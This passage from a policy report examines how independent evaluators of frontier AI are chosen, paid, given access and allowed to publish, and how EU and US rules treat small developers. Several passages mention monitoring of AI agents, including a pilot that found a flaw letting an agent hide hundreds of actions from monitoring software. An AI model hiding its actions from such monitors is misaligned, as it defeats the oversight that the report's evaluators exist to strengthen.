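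Other evaluators apparently feel the same pressure. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new auditor laws, as saying evaluators have told her that they "have to be careful" if they want companies to invite them again. The remark is second-hand and the evaluators are unnamed, but it fits METR's own admission. California's SB 813 bans payments that depend on the result of an assessment, but this would not stop an evaluator from worrying about being invited back.

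### Evaluators inside the companies

Previously, most outside evaluators tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring software covers every agent it runs. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as the developer's employees, and it would benefit from this because it is becoming an embedded evaluator.

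After Amodei and Altman promised in September to embed evaluators, Anthropic chose and directly paid Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Anthropic explained that the work was urgent and that nobody had settled how to fund independent evaluation, though it thought the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources" (CNBC, 2026). It also said that METR and other nonprofits planned to use their own money to test parts of the arrangement.

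By 16 October Anthropic had given METR employee-level access. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who welcomed this but objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, and Krell replied that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, who rotate. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so six people would be more than a tenth of them. It could not send that many to every frontier developer without neglecting its other work.

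OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo's team will work at OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and will choose which employees the team can interview. Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI said METR's assessment would be less extensive than the one METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that these terms don't match the employee-like access Altman had promised. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the article quotes the terms from the companies' own announcements.

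The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. However, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he calls the evaluators credible and their investigations valuable, and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. He hopes the company will treat these agreements as a pilot and expand access later. OpenAI describes them as part of its commitments under the White House accord, which is also voluntary, so the company could end them or offer less next time.

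### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at the company.

Korbak says OpenAI told him he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR. He says he received no details and nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). He believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three fired researchers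 also wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership, warning that the dismissals had frightened their former colleagues.

In a statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI says that the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It says that its investigation found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. It also says that it agrees with the researchers about keeping models open to monitoring and remains committed to outside assessors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

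Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to distance itself from METR. OpenAI did sign its new agreement with METR about six weeks later, but with a narrower scope than METR wanted.

Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals could affect evaluations. Outsiders often learn what to ask for from employees, who will say less if they don't know which conversations could get them fired. If OpenAI is right, it also had reason to fear leaks. A written agreement could help with both problems by listing the people and subjects open to the evaluator and protecting employees who answer within those limits.

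### Control over the published report

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the Hugging Face report, apart from a general description of its terms. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 short passages, so the researchers had to paraphrase others. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong concluded that OpenAI had broad editorial control and that the report could not count as independent.

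That conclusion leaves out a useful safeguard. The researchers could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an explanation in the text, and they wrote that it had not. If OpenAI had cut a major finding and refused to let them describe the cut, readers would at least have learned that something important was missing.

METR and Redwood accepted weaker terms for another project at OpenAI, a trial of embedded evaluation from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher to examine the software that monitors OpenAI's agents. The researchers found several weaknesses, including one that could have let an agent hide hundreds of actions. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got only a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. This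 time the evaluators could not reveal what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked the fixes.

The arrangement is similar when several companies take part. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report, and each company could approve which of its non-public evidence METR published.

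In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging the most advanced AI companies to use evaluators who have full editorial control and who disclose and limit their conflicts of interest. They also suggested that companies admit several groups of evaluators and give them the same access as the companies' own safety staff. The signatories included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. The letter is not binding, and some signatories would benefit if evaluators got more work.

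Anthropic and OpenAI have said they support editorial independence. In an opinion column in the Indian newspaper Financial Express, an investor and adviser to companies proposes a way to put this into practice. Evaluators would control their technical conclusions, companies could correct mistakes, and an independent reviewer with security expertise would decide what was too dangerous to publish. The report would still record the conclusion, the reason for each redaction and any serious disagreement.

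Suppose an evaluator finds that a developer's monitoring software misses 30 percent of what its agents do. The developer objects that the true figure is 20 percent, that the report explains how to avoid detection, and that the report's word "inadequate" is too harsh. Under the column's proposal, the developer could show the evaluator its own count, and the evaluator would correct the figure if the evidence persuaded it. The reviewer would remove the instructions for avoiding detection. "Inadequate" would stay, and the developer could publish a reply.

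Readers also need to know how much the evaluator could see. Brundage, who works for the auditing organisation AVERI, and colleagues designed four levels of audit, called AI Assurance Levels, partly to show this. They recommend the lowest, AAL-1, for frontier AI in general, although auditors at that level rely heavily on what the company tells them. They want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon, which would require more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and an examination of risks across the whole company.

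An assessment in which the developer chose the interviewees and could withhold documents would appear to fit AAL-1, even if the evaluators spent four months in its offices. Printing the level on the cover would make it harder for a company to present such an assessment as a full audit. But the level would not show who chose and paid the auditor, and a company could still commission an AAL-2 audit from a firm that got most of its income from that company. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and work under standard contract terms. They propose waiting periods before people can move between companies and auditors.

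### Pooled funding

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, shares Scholl's worry that AI evaluators will end up like the credit rating agencies. She wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators, so that developers no longer pay them directly. Anthropic has endorsed the idea, though it currently pays Accenture directly.

If an evaluator earns $5 million from each of four developers, losing one over an unfavourable report cuts its income by a quarter. A pooled fund would remove this threat only if developers could no longer choose their evaluators, because a strict evaluator could otherwise still lose the work. Ending fees may not be enough either, since METR takes none from developers but still worries about access to their models.

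A company that provides $60 million of a $100 million voluntary fund could threaten to leave if the fund hired an evaluator it disliked. Fixed contributions for several years would reduce this power, and a compulsory levy would remove the option of leaving. A levy could also be based on revenue, so that a small developer would pay less than a large one.

The fund would need to cover computing as well as salaries, or evaluators would go back to asking developers for free credits. A law could instead require each developer to supply the computing its evaluator needs.

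### Assignment by lot

Assigning evaluators at random would stop rating shopping, and the panel advising California's governor has suggested that officials might assign evaluators to companies. If four of five licensed evaluators each wrongly pass 10 percent of unsafe models and the fifth passes 50 percent, a developer that chooses the lenient one has a 50 percent chance of getting an unsafe model through, compared with 18 percent under random assignment. The lenient evaluator would still get a fifth of the work, so the regulator would also need to repeat some evaluations, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

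A lottery among very few evaluators may be predictable, because some would lack the right expertise and others would have conflicts of interest. If a developer needed a test of biological risks, only two of five evaluators might be suitable, and the developer could easily guess which one would be chosen. A longer assignment, perhaps two or three years, would give evaluators time to learn the company's systems, but also to become friends with its staff.

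AI companies also fear that evaluators will pass their secrets to competitors, and an evaluator assigned by lot to one developer after another would have many chances to do so. The monitoring trial at OpenAI offers a partial solution, since its evaluators used devices that OpenAI had issued and that never left the building. Developers might still object to a particular person, and a regulator would have to distinguish a real security concern from an attempt to keep out a strict evaluator.

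### Government payment

A government that employed evaluators, or contracted them directly, could protect them from losing income when they criticised a developer. It would also have to give them a legal right of access, because public funding alone does not oblige companies to let them in. Governments can want lenient reports too, for instance if a company is a major employer or supplies their armed forces. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", and an evaluator whose budget depended on an administration with that view might hesitate to embarrass those executives.

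The EU divides this power among a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, set up in June 2026, with no more than three from any country. The panel can warn the European Commission that a model poses a concrete risk, which allows the Commission to use its investigative powers. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. A company would find it hard to win over so many experts from different countries, but the panel mostly gives advice. According to TNW, setting up the panel also does not settle who pays for the computing that an investigation needs.

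### Compulsory insurance

Weil thinks letting developers choose and pay their verifiers is a basic flaw in the proposals for IVOs, including Connecticut's pilot scheme, which lets a state department approve up to five IVOs. His alternative is compulsory liability insurance. An insurer could hire an evaluator and use its report to set the premium. The insurer would want an accurate report, because a flattering one would lead it to charge too little.

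A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI gives a further reason to involve insurers. Making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours, but the owner has little reason to consider them when deciding how much to spend. An insurer that covers most of the street gains from protecting all the houses. An insurer with several AI developers as clients could similarly benefit from a safety method they all adopted.

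Insurers seem reluctant to take on these risks. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* relays a Financial Times report that companies including AIG and WR Berkley have asked for official permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI systems. Another insurer called the technology a "black box". *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and CSIS says that even then insurers could price the risk but could not make customers reduce it. Compulsory insurance would therefore still depend on good evaluators with access to the companies.

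Insurance would also be weakest against the largest disasters. If a catastrophe with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year would cause $50 billion in damage, the expected harm is $50 million a year. An insurer whose payout was capped at $500 million would expect to lose only $500,000 a year, so it would not pay $2 million for an assessment, even one that removed the danger completely. Insurance could work better for smaller and more frequent losses, such as customers' claims over faulty software.

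### Public authorities can be captured too

Companies could adopt weaker versions of most of these proposals without a new law. A public authority could make the proposals binding, but then companies would have a reason to influence it.

| Proposal | What companies could do voluntarily | What a public authority could add | How companies might influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Pay into a fund | Collect a compulsory levy | Lobby for a low levy or seats on the fund's board |
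| Assignment by lot | Agree to accept whichever evaluator is drawn | Make developers accept the evaluator and grant access | Shape the rules on who may enter the lottery |
| Government payment | Cooperate with public evaluators | Employ or hire evaluators | Press for budget cuts or offer evaluators better-paid jobs |
| Compulsory insurance | Buy insurance | Set a minimum level of cover | Lobby for a low minimum or broad exclusions |
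| Editorial independence | Sign contracts that protect evaluators' conclusions | Decide disputes over redactions | Exaggerate security risks that officials cannot easily check |

The Gujarat experiment does not show that a regulator would run such a system well, because Duflo and colleagues, not the regulator, assigned the auditors and raised the money for the central fund. Before the experiment, the Board had the power to strike off dishonest auditors, yet false reports were common. An AI regulator might have the same problem if it ran a good lottery but admitted to it only evaluators the industry liked.

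Evaluators and insurers, like AI companies, would try to influence the rules, because evaluators would gain from guaranteed work and a generous levy, and insurers from a law that created customers for them. Fathom's chief executive told CNBC that his organisation had helped to draft language for the FRONTIER Act, which would guarantee customers for the IVOs that Fathom promotes. That help may have improved the bill, but lawmakers who relied on it would still need advice from people without a stake in the market.

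A legislature could make some forms of influence harder by fixing the levy as a share of revenue and requiring the regulator to hold the lottery in public. It could also require back-check results to be published, so that outsiders would notice if the regulator kept a careless evaluator on its list. Separate bodies could hold the money, license the evaluators and decide on redactions. A developer that won over one of them would gain less than if one body did all three jobs, but each body would need people who understand frontier models well enough to challenge the developers' claims.

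## Do exemptions and cost support protect small developers?

The simplest way to spare small developers the cost of assessment is to exempt them, as most of the American frontier laws do. But an exemption can leave a dangerous model without an outside check, and it gives a company just below the limit a reason to stay there. A government can instead require the assessment and help with the cost. The EU has many measures of this kind, but most are for makers of high-risk systems, and the rules for those systems do not apply until December 2027. The best evidence for this kind of help comes from a British scheme for financial start-ups, whose members raised about 15 percent more capital after joining.

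### What each threshold catches

Compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, and revenue is a guide to what its developer can afford. Spending on AI gives some indication of both, but all three measures are incomplete.

| Threshold | What it catches well | What it misses | How a company could stay below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Large general-purpose models | Small specialised models, and models trained on a larger model's answers | Stop training just short of the limit |
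| Revenue | Companies that can afford an assessment | Well-funded start-ups, and developers that give their models away | Delay sales |
| AI spending | Well-funded start-ups with few customers | Cheap but dangerous models | Delay spending, or book it as something else |
| Staff, turnover and assets | Ordinary small businesses | Companies with few staff and a powerful model | Use contractors |

Suppose a company with 20 staff trains a model to design viruses for gene therapy, using 10^24 operations, and earns $3 million a year. No American frontier law covers it, because it used only 1 percent of the compute set by the thresholds and its revenue is far below every limit. Yet its model might be more useful to someone making a biological weapon than a chatbot trained with 200 times as much compute.

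Combining thresholds can widen the gaps. The FRONTIER Act's audit duty applies only to developers that exceed both its revenue limit and its spending limit. A laboratory that spent $3 billion over three years and gave its models away would avoid audits as long as its revenue stayed below $50 million. Covering developers that exceed either limit would close this gap but also bring in some smaller companies. Because the bill counts affiliates, a rich company could not avoid audits by putting its model in a small subsidiary.

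Developers below the bill's limits would still have some duties. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, small frontier developers would owe incident reports and model reports, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. One day at the maximum would cost a company with $10 million in annual revenue 10 percent of that revenue, compared with 0.01 percent for a company with $10 billion.

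The EU decides separately who has a duty and who gets help meeting it. To count as a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME), a company must have fewer than 250 staff and either turnover of no more than €50 million or assets of no more than €43 million. A model developer with 200 staff, €5 million in turnover and €1 billion worth of computers could therefore be an SME, but that status would not exempt it from the EU's rules on systemic-risk models.

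### Adapted models and open weights

Many small developers adapt an existing model instead of training their own. Adapting a model may take very little compute, but the adapted model keeps most of the original's abilities and may have weaker safeguards.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to use more than 2 × 10^25. Hardly any start-up will use that much, so the rule protects small developers well. But a company could remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that compute and not become responsible for the model.

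The FRONTIER Act counts substantial modifications towards its threshold, so a start-up could cross it by adding 2 × 10^25 operations to a model that originally took 9 × 10^25. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write criteria for what counts as substantial. Broad criteria could make start-ups report on models that other companies largely built, while narrow ones could let a developer remove safeguards without telling anyone.

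Open-weight models are an even harder case. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can take them back, and users can train the safeguards away. Assessment before release therefore matters more than for a model that stays on its developer's servers. But a revenue threshold works badly for models that developers give away, and start-ups that build on free models would suffer if new duties stopped developers from releasing them. According to Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), the Rutgers law professor Ellen Goodman told a panel in September that "no one knows how to deal with distributed open weight models".

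One compromise would be to require developers of any size to test for dangerous abilities before release, but to drop duties that open developers cannot carry out, such as monitoring every user. Open developers would still have to pay for the tests.

### The cliff at the threshold

A company that crosses a threshold can suddenly owe the full cost of assessment. American accounting law offers evidence of how companies respond. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed companies to report on their internal financial controls and have an outside auditor check them. Regulators repeatedly postponed this duty for companies whose public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold, was below $75 million.

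Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) found that companies with a reason to stay under the limit invested less, paid more cash to shareholders, announced more bad news and reported lower earnings than comparable companies. The bad news and lower earnings would tend to keep their share prices down. Iliev (2010) compared companies just above the limit with those just below it and found that compliance raised audit fees, led companies to report earnings more cautiously and, on balance, reduced the market value of small companies.

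The two studies suggest that the exemption spared small companies a real cost but discouraged some of them from growing. Both cover the early years of the rule, when companies and auditors had little practice with it. Market value also leaves out benefits to people who own no shares. This would matter more in AI, where a catastrophe would mostly harm people with no connection to the developer.

A company's incentive to stay below the threshold depends on the assessment fee and the profit it would make by growing. Suppose the threshold is annual revenue of R, an assessment costs F a year, and the company keeps a share m of each extra dollar of revenue as profit. Crossing the threshold is profitable only if the company expects its revenue to exceed R + F/m. If F is $2 million and m is 20 percent, revenue must exceed the threshold by more than $10 million. With a threshold of $50 million, a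 company that could grow to $58 million would earn $1.6 million in extra profit but pay $2 million for the assessment, so it would be better off not crossing the threshold.

The same $10 million cost is only 2 percent of a $500 million threshold, so Illinois's audit rule probably gives few companies a reason to stay below it. If the threshold were $10 million, a company would have to double its revenue before crossing it was worthwhile. Low thresholds therefore distort companies' growth the most, unless the duties above them are cheap.

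A compute threshold is easier to stay under, because a developer chooses in advance how long to train a model. Training with 9.5 × 10^25 operations instead of 1.05 × 10^26 would keep a start-up below the American threshold and would probably make little difference to the model's abilities.

A government can avoid a sudden jump in costs at the revenue threshold by phasing in the charge. It might charge a company 5 percent of its revenue above $10 million, up to the full $2 million at revenue of $50 million, and cover the rest itself. A company with revenue of $12 million would then pay $100,000. Counting revenue over 36 months, as the FRONTIER Act would, also helps, because one good year has less effect on the total.

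In July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act. One of its aims is to stop companies from facing the rules for large enterprises as soon as they outgrow the SME definition. It therefore extends some of the help for SMEs to "small mid-caps", which the Commission defines as companies with fewer than 750 staff and either no more than €150 million in turnover or no more than €129 million in assets.

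There is already pressure to raise that limit. In June, Regulation Tomorrow's *European Parliament announces agreement on simplified rules for small mid-cap companies* (2026) reported a provisional deal to set higher limits in several other EU laws, at 1,000 staff and either €200 million in turnover or €172 million in assets. A company with 900 staff might then count as a small mid-cap under financial rules but not under the AI Act, and could reasonably question the difference.

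The Omnibus also keeps an exemption for high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply. These systems will be exempt until their makers change the design significantly, though makers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If one company starts selling software that ranks job applicants in 2026 and another starts in 2028, the first can keep selling an unchanged product without a conformity assessment, while the second needs one before its first sale. Small companies with existing products save money too, but the exemption doesn't help new companies and discourages improvements to old software.

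### How the duty reaches exempt companies

A small company may have to prove that its AI is safe even if no law requires it to, because its customers have legal duties. Suppose a large company sells hiring software, which the EU classes as high-risk, and buys the part that reads CVs from a company with 15 staff. Under the AI Act, the two must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the supplier will give so that the large company can meet its obligations. The Omnibus adds fines for breaking this rule. The 15-person company does not need a conformity assessment, but if it has ten such customers, it may have to answer ten different sets of questions.

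This rule exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. The AI Office can publish standard contract terms, which would let a small supplier prepare one set of documents instead of ten.

Governments can have the same effect when they buy AI systems. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from requiring independent audits of frontier models, but it would preserve their rules on what they buy and use. A state could therefore refuse to buy an AI system that has not been independently assessed. A start-up that sells mainly to schools and hospitals would then need an assessment to stay in business, however small it was.

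Insurers could also ask for an assessment before offering cover, though many seem reluctant to cover AI at all. Customers may go further than the law requires, as websites apparently did when they dropped small technology vendors after the GDPR took effect. An exemption does not help a start-up whose customers buy only from assessed companies.

### What small companies get under the AI Act

The EU gives SMEs more help than it gives small mid-caps.

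| Help | SMEs | Small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|
| Lower conformity-assessment fees | Yes, in proportion to size | No |
| Short form for technical documentation | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified quality management system | Yes, unless they have partner or linked companies | No, but the system may be in proportion to their size |
| Regulatory sandboxes | Free access, and priority in national and EU sandboxes | Priority in an EU-level sandbox |
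| Lower maximum fines | Yes | Yes, except for prohibited uses of AI |

The fee reduction in the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 62*) does nothing for most makers of high-risk systems, who assess their own products and pay no fee. Where a notified body does examine a product, halving the fee would save at most €11,500, based on an earlier Commission estimate of the price. The article does not specify who would make up the difference, so a notified body with a full order book could lose money on each small client and might serve large ones first.

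The change to quality management systems could save much more. Until this year only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, could use a simplified version. The Omnibus opens it to all SMEs without partner or linked companies. If the simplified version cost half as much as a full one, it would save a start-up €96,500 to €165,000 on the Commission's estimates. The actual saving depends on guidelines that the Commission must write without lowering the level of protection. The condition about partners excludes most small companies in which a larger business holds at least a quarter of the shares, with exceptions for investors such as venture capital funds.

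For most violations, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for SMEs and now small mid-caps. A company with €10 million in turnover therefore faces a maximum fine of €300,000 instead of €15 million. These lower limits do not cover the separate fines for providers of general-purpose models, so a small company that trained a very powerful model could still face the €15 million maximum.

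ACT, a trade group for app developers, claims in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) that the high-risk rules were disproportionate for small companies and that the Omnibus addresses several of its concerns. Nobody can yet measure whether the changes save companies money, because the EU has postponed the rules they affect. For now, the delay itself is the main benefit for small and large companies alike.

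### Sandboxes and the evidence for them

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised environment in which a company can develop and test a product with advice from officials. Under the amended article in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, the company and the authority agree on a plan, test the system for a limited time and finish with an exit report. Notified bodies must take the report into account and speed up their own assessment to a reasonable extent. If the company follows the plan and the official guidance in good faith, it cannot be fined under the AI Act, but it remains liable for any harm it causes to others.

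According to the European Commission's *Article 58*, access is free for SMEs, apart from exceptional costs. However, the report does not replace a conformity assessment. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft implementing regulation* notes that it would not have the legal effect of a declaration of conformity under the draft rules.

Few companies have been able to use a regulatory sandbox. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) cites a count from August 2025, when only Spain had one in operation, five countries were setting one up and 16 had not announced any plans. The Omnibus has since given governments another year to set them up, until August 2027. Spain's sandbox began with 12 high-risk systems and closed in June 2026. It received 44 applications, and 11 systems completed the programme (Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, *Government successfully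 concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox*, 2026). If all 27 member states ran a sandbox of the same size, about 300 systems would complete each round.

The 16 guides that Spanish officials published, based on what they learned, may be Spain's most widely useful product. Any company can read them, including a checklist manual, without joining. The guides are not binding, but a start-up can use them to learn its obligations before paying a consultant.

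The new EU-level sandbox will probably help start-ups less, even though SMEs and small mid-caps have priority. It is open only to systems that the AI Office supervises. These are mainly systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model and systems that are part of a very large online platform. A small company that builds an application on another company's model would generally have to use a national sandbox.

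The strongest evidence on regulatory sandboxes comes from finance. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first sandbox, admitting its first group of companies in November 2016. Each company got a case officer, help with its paperwork and limited permission to try its product on real customers for six months. In *Inside the regulatory sandbox*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) studied funding for British financial start-ups from 2014 to mid-2019, by which time the regulator had accepted 118 companies in five groups.

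The regulator chose companies it considered innovative, so a simple comparison with everyone else would have been unfair. Cornelli and colleagues therefore compared companies that had entered the sandbox with those accepted in a later group. After entering, companies raised about 15 percent, or $700,000, more capital, and their probability of raising any rose by 50 percent. A second comparison, with companies of similar age, location and industry that never entered, gave almost the same result. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), the published version, also reports that entrants were more likely to survive and obtained more patents.

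The effect was largest for small and young companies, and smaller where the chief executive had a background in financial law. Most of it came in the first two quarters, and after a year it was no longer statistically significant. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that admission reassured investors who could not judge a company for themselves, and that the case officers reduced legal costs. This supports the argument that a trusted assessment can help an unknown company more than a well-known one.

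The study cannot show that a sandbox makes products safer, and Cornelli and colleagues say it was too early to measure the effect on consumers or financial stability. Investors may also have moved money away from companies the regulator did not choose, in which case some start-ups gained at the expense of others. A sandbox with 25 places every six months excludes many applicants, and being excluded may make them look worse to investors.

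An AI sandbox might have weaker effects. A British company needed the regulator's permission to sell its product, and the sandbox helped it get that permission. Most European makers of high-risk AI can sign their own declaration, so they have less to gain from an official's approval. Marcelin also warns that companies might look for the least strict national sandbox, a form of rating shopping at public expense.

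### Korean certificates, vouchers and public tools

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, combines voluntary certification with support for small companies. The science ministry may give small and medium-sized companies information, administrative help and money to get their AI verified or certified. Companies that offer high-impact AI, such as systems for medical or hiring decisions, have to make an effort to get it certified beforehand. Public bodies that want to use such systems should consider certified products first, so a certificate has some commercial value. But the ministry does not have to provide the support, so a small company could lose a public contract because it could not afford certification.

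A voucher is public money that a company can spend with any accredited evaluator. Unlike a compulsory fee cut, it pays the evaluator in full, so the evaluator has no reason to avoid small clients. Vouchers work less well when evaluators are scarce. If evaluators can carry out only 20 assessments a year and 30 companies each have a $1 million voucher, there will still be only 20 assessments. Evaluators can then raise their prices, and much of the public money would go to the higher fees.

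Free testing software, such as the UK's Inspect, avoids that problem because any number of companies can use it at once. A developer still needs someone who knows how to run the tests and interpret the results. A customer or regulator would also want to know that someone other than the developer had run the tests.

Governments also provide computing power. Europe's publicly funded "AI factories" give start-ups time on supercomputers, and an American pilot, the National AI Research Resource, does the same for researchers. This helps small developers train and test their own models. Outside evaluators can use public computers to test open-weight models. Closed models run only on machines their developers control, so evaluators need paid access or free credits to test them.

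### Reusing another company's assessment

If a start-up adapts a large developer's model, an evaluator could reduce the cost of assessment by accepting the existing tests of the original and examining only what the start-up changed. For a medical chatbot, those changes could include the new training data, the hospital records it can read and any safeguards the start-up has removed.

According to the OECD's roadmap, an opinion post on the organisation's site, tests by the company that makes a model may differ from those by the companies that deploy it. The developer might show that its model does not help to make weapons, but this would not show that a chatbot built on it gives correct drug doses. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident, so an evaluator would have to repeat some of the original tests.

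The Omnibus makes reuse somewhat easier in the EU. When a company turns an existing system into a high-risk one, for example by giving it a new purpose, the original provider must supply technical documents, describe known limitations and failures, and allow access for testing. But a provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A large developer could therefore refuse to help start-ups that might compete with its own products.

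If a $2 million assessment is compulsory for a company with $10 million in revenue, support could reduce the price as follows.

| Support | Cost of the work | What the company pays | Share of its revenue | What others pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | $2 million | 20% | Nothing |
| 50 percent fee cut | $2 million | $1 million | 10% | $1 million |
| Reused assessment that halves the work | $1 million | $1 million | 10% | Nothing |
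| Both | $1 million | $0.5 million | 5% | $0.5 million |

The fee cut and the reused assessment save the company the same amount, but the fee cut shifts the cost to someone else, while reuse avoids the work. Even with both, the company pays 5 percent of its revenue. That is 250 times the share that a company with $10 billion in revenue would pay for a full assessment.

Reuse also favours start-ups that adapt existing models over those that train their own. A start-up that trains its own model has no earlier assessment to reuse, so with a fee cut it would pay $1 million, twice as much as a competitor that adapted a large company's model. If regulators relied heavily on reuse, they could encourage start-ups to build on the largest developers' models instead of competing with them. A public institute could reduce that dependence by assessing the most popular open-weight models and letting everyone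 use the results.

### Costs, queues and dangerous models

Support for small developers uses public money that governments could spend on testing. Giving 200 companies a year $1 million each would cost $200 million a year, while the UK's institute started with about £100 million to last until 2030. A government with a small budget might protect more people by hiring evaluators instead.

Subsidies also do little to shorten the queue. The company in the earlier example loses $9 million while it waits nine months for an evaluator, so both forms of support together would only cut its total cost from $11 million to $9.5 million. If reuse halved the work for every client and that cut the wait to four and a half months, the total would be $5 million, and the company would save far more from the shorter wait than from the lower fees.

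Companies can also influence who gets support. The rise in the EU's size limits shows that the definition of "small" can expand, and companies just above the limits have the strongest reason to lobby for another increase. Evaluators would benefit from vouchers that guarantee them customers. Officials who choose companies for a sandbox could favour those with good connections. Publishing the selection criteria and a list of recipients would make favouritism easier to spot.

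The most serious objection to exemptions is that a dangerous model needs testing no matter who made it. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by allowing the Secretary of Commerce to suspend any frontier developer's model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, including a small developer's. But only the very large developers would have an IVO with a duty to warn of such a risk. For the others, the government would depend on its own tests, tips or the developer's reports. A suspension could also ruin a small company. A provisional order could last 45 days, and Amuse on X argues that investors and engineers may leave a small developer before its case is over.

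A cheap screening test for every model with a risky purpose would avoid some of this cost. Suppose a regulator screened 100 small biological models at $20,000 each and ordered a full $2 million assessment for the ten with the most worrying results. This would cost $22 million, compared with $200 million for fully assessing all 100. The screening would miss some dangerous models, so the regulator would also have to examine a few of the models that passed. But companies with harmless models would pay very little, and the public could afford to cover their screening.

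### Help for small evaluators

Small evaluators also face fixed costs, and helping them can shorten everyone's wait for an assessment. The Omnibus simplifies the approval of notified bodies. A body that wants to assess both medical devices and the AI inside them can make a single application where the product's own rules provide for one, and it can reuse documents from its earlier approvals. Bodies are also approved by type of system, so a specialist in face recognition can apply for that alone.

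Some of these changes favour established bodies. Under certain conditions, bodies that already inspect products such as medical devices may start assessing the AI in those products before getting their own approval under the AI Act. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for it. A new organisation that knows a lot about AI but has never inspected a product must get approval first. This is a reasonable way to increase capacity quickly, but the established bodies will have built up clients by the time newcomers arrive.

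The FRONTIER Act would let a licensed IVO subcontract specialised parts of an assessment while remaining responsible for all of it. A university group with expertise in one biological risk could do such work without paying for a licence. But the group would depend on the IVO for contracts and might hesitate to contradict it. A regulator could also hire the group directly to repeat a sample of the IVO's tests.

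Computing costs are another obstacle. At the panel covered by Broadband Breakfast, Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer at the University of Texas, said the world was moving into a "tokenocracy", in which only people who can pay for access to models and chips can do the research needed to hold developers to account. He pointed to the Hugging Face investigation, which relied on OpenAI's free credits. Publicly funded credits that evaluators could spend with any developer would cost little compared with subsidies for developers, since the investigators' $400,000 is less than half of one $1 million subsidy. A law could also require developers to accept the credits at their normal prices, so that they could not keep evaluators out by charging them more.

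## How can requirements be revised without being weakened?

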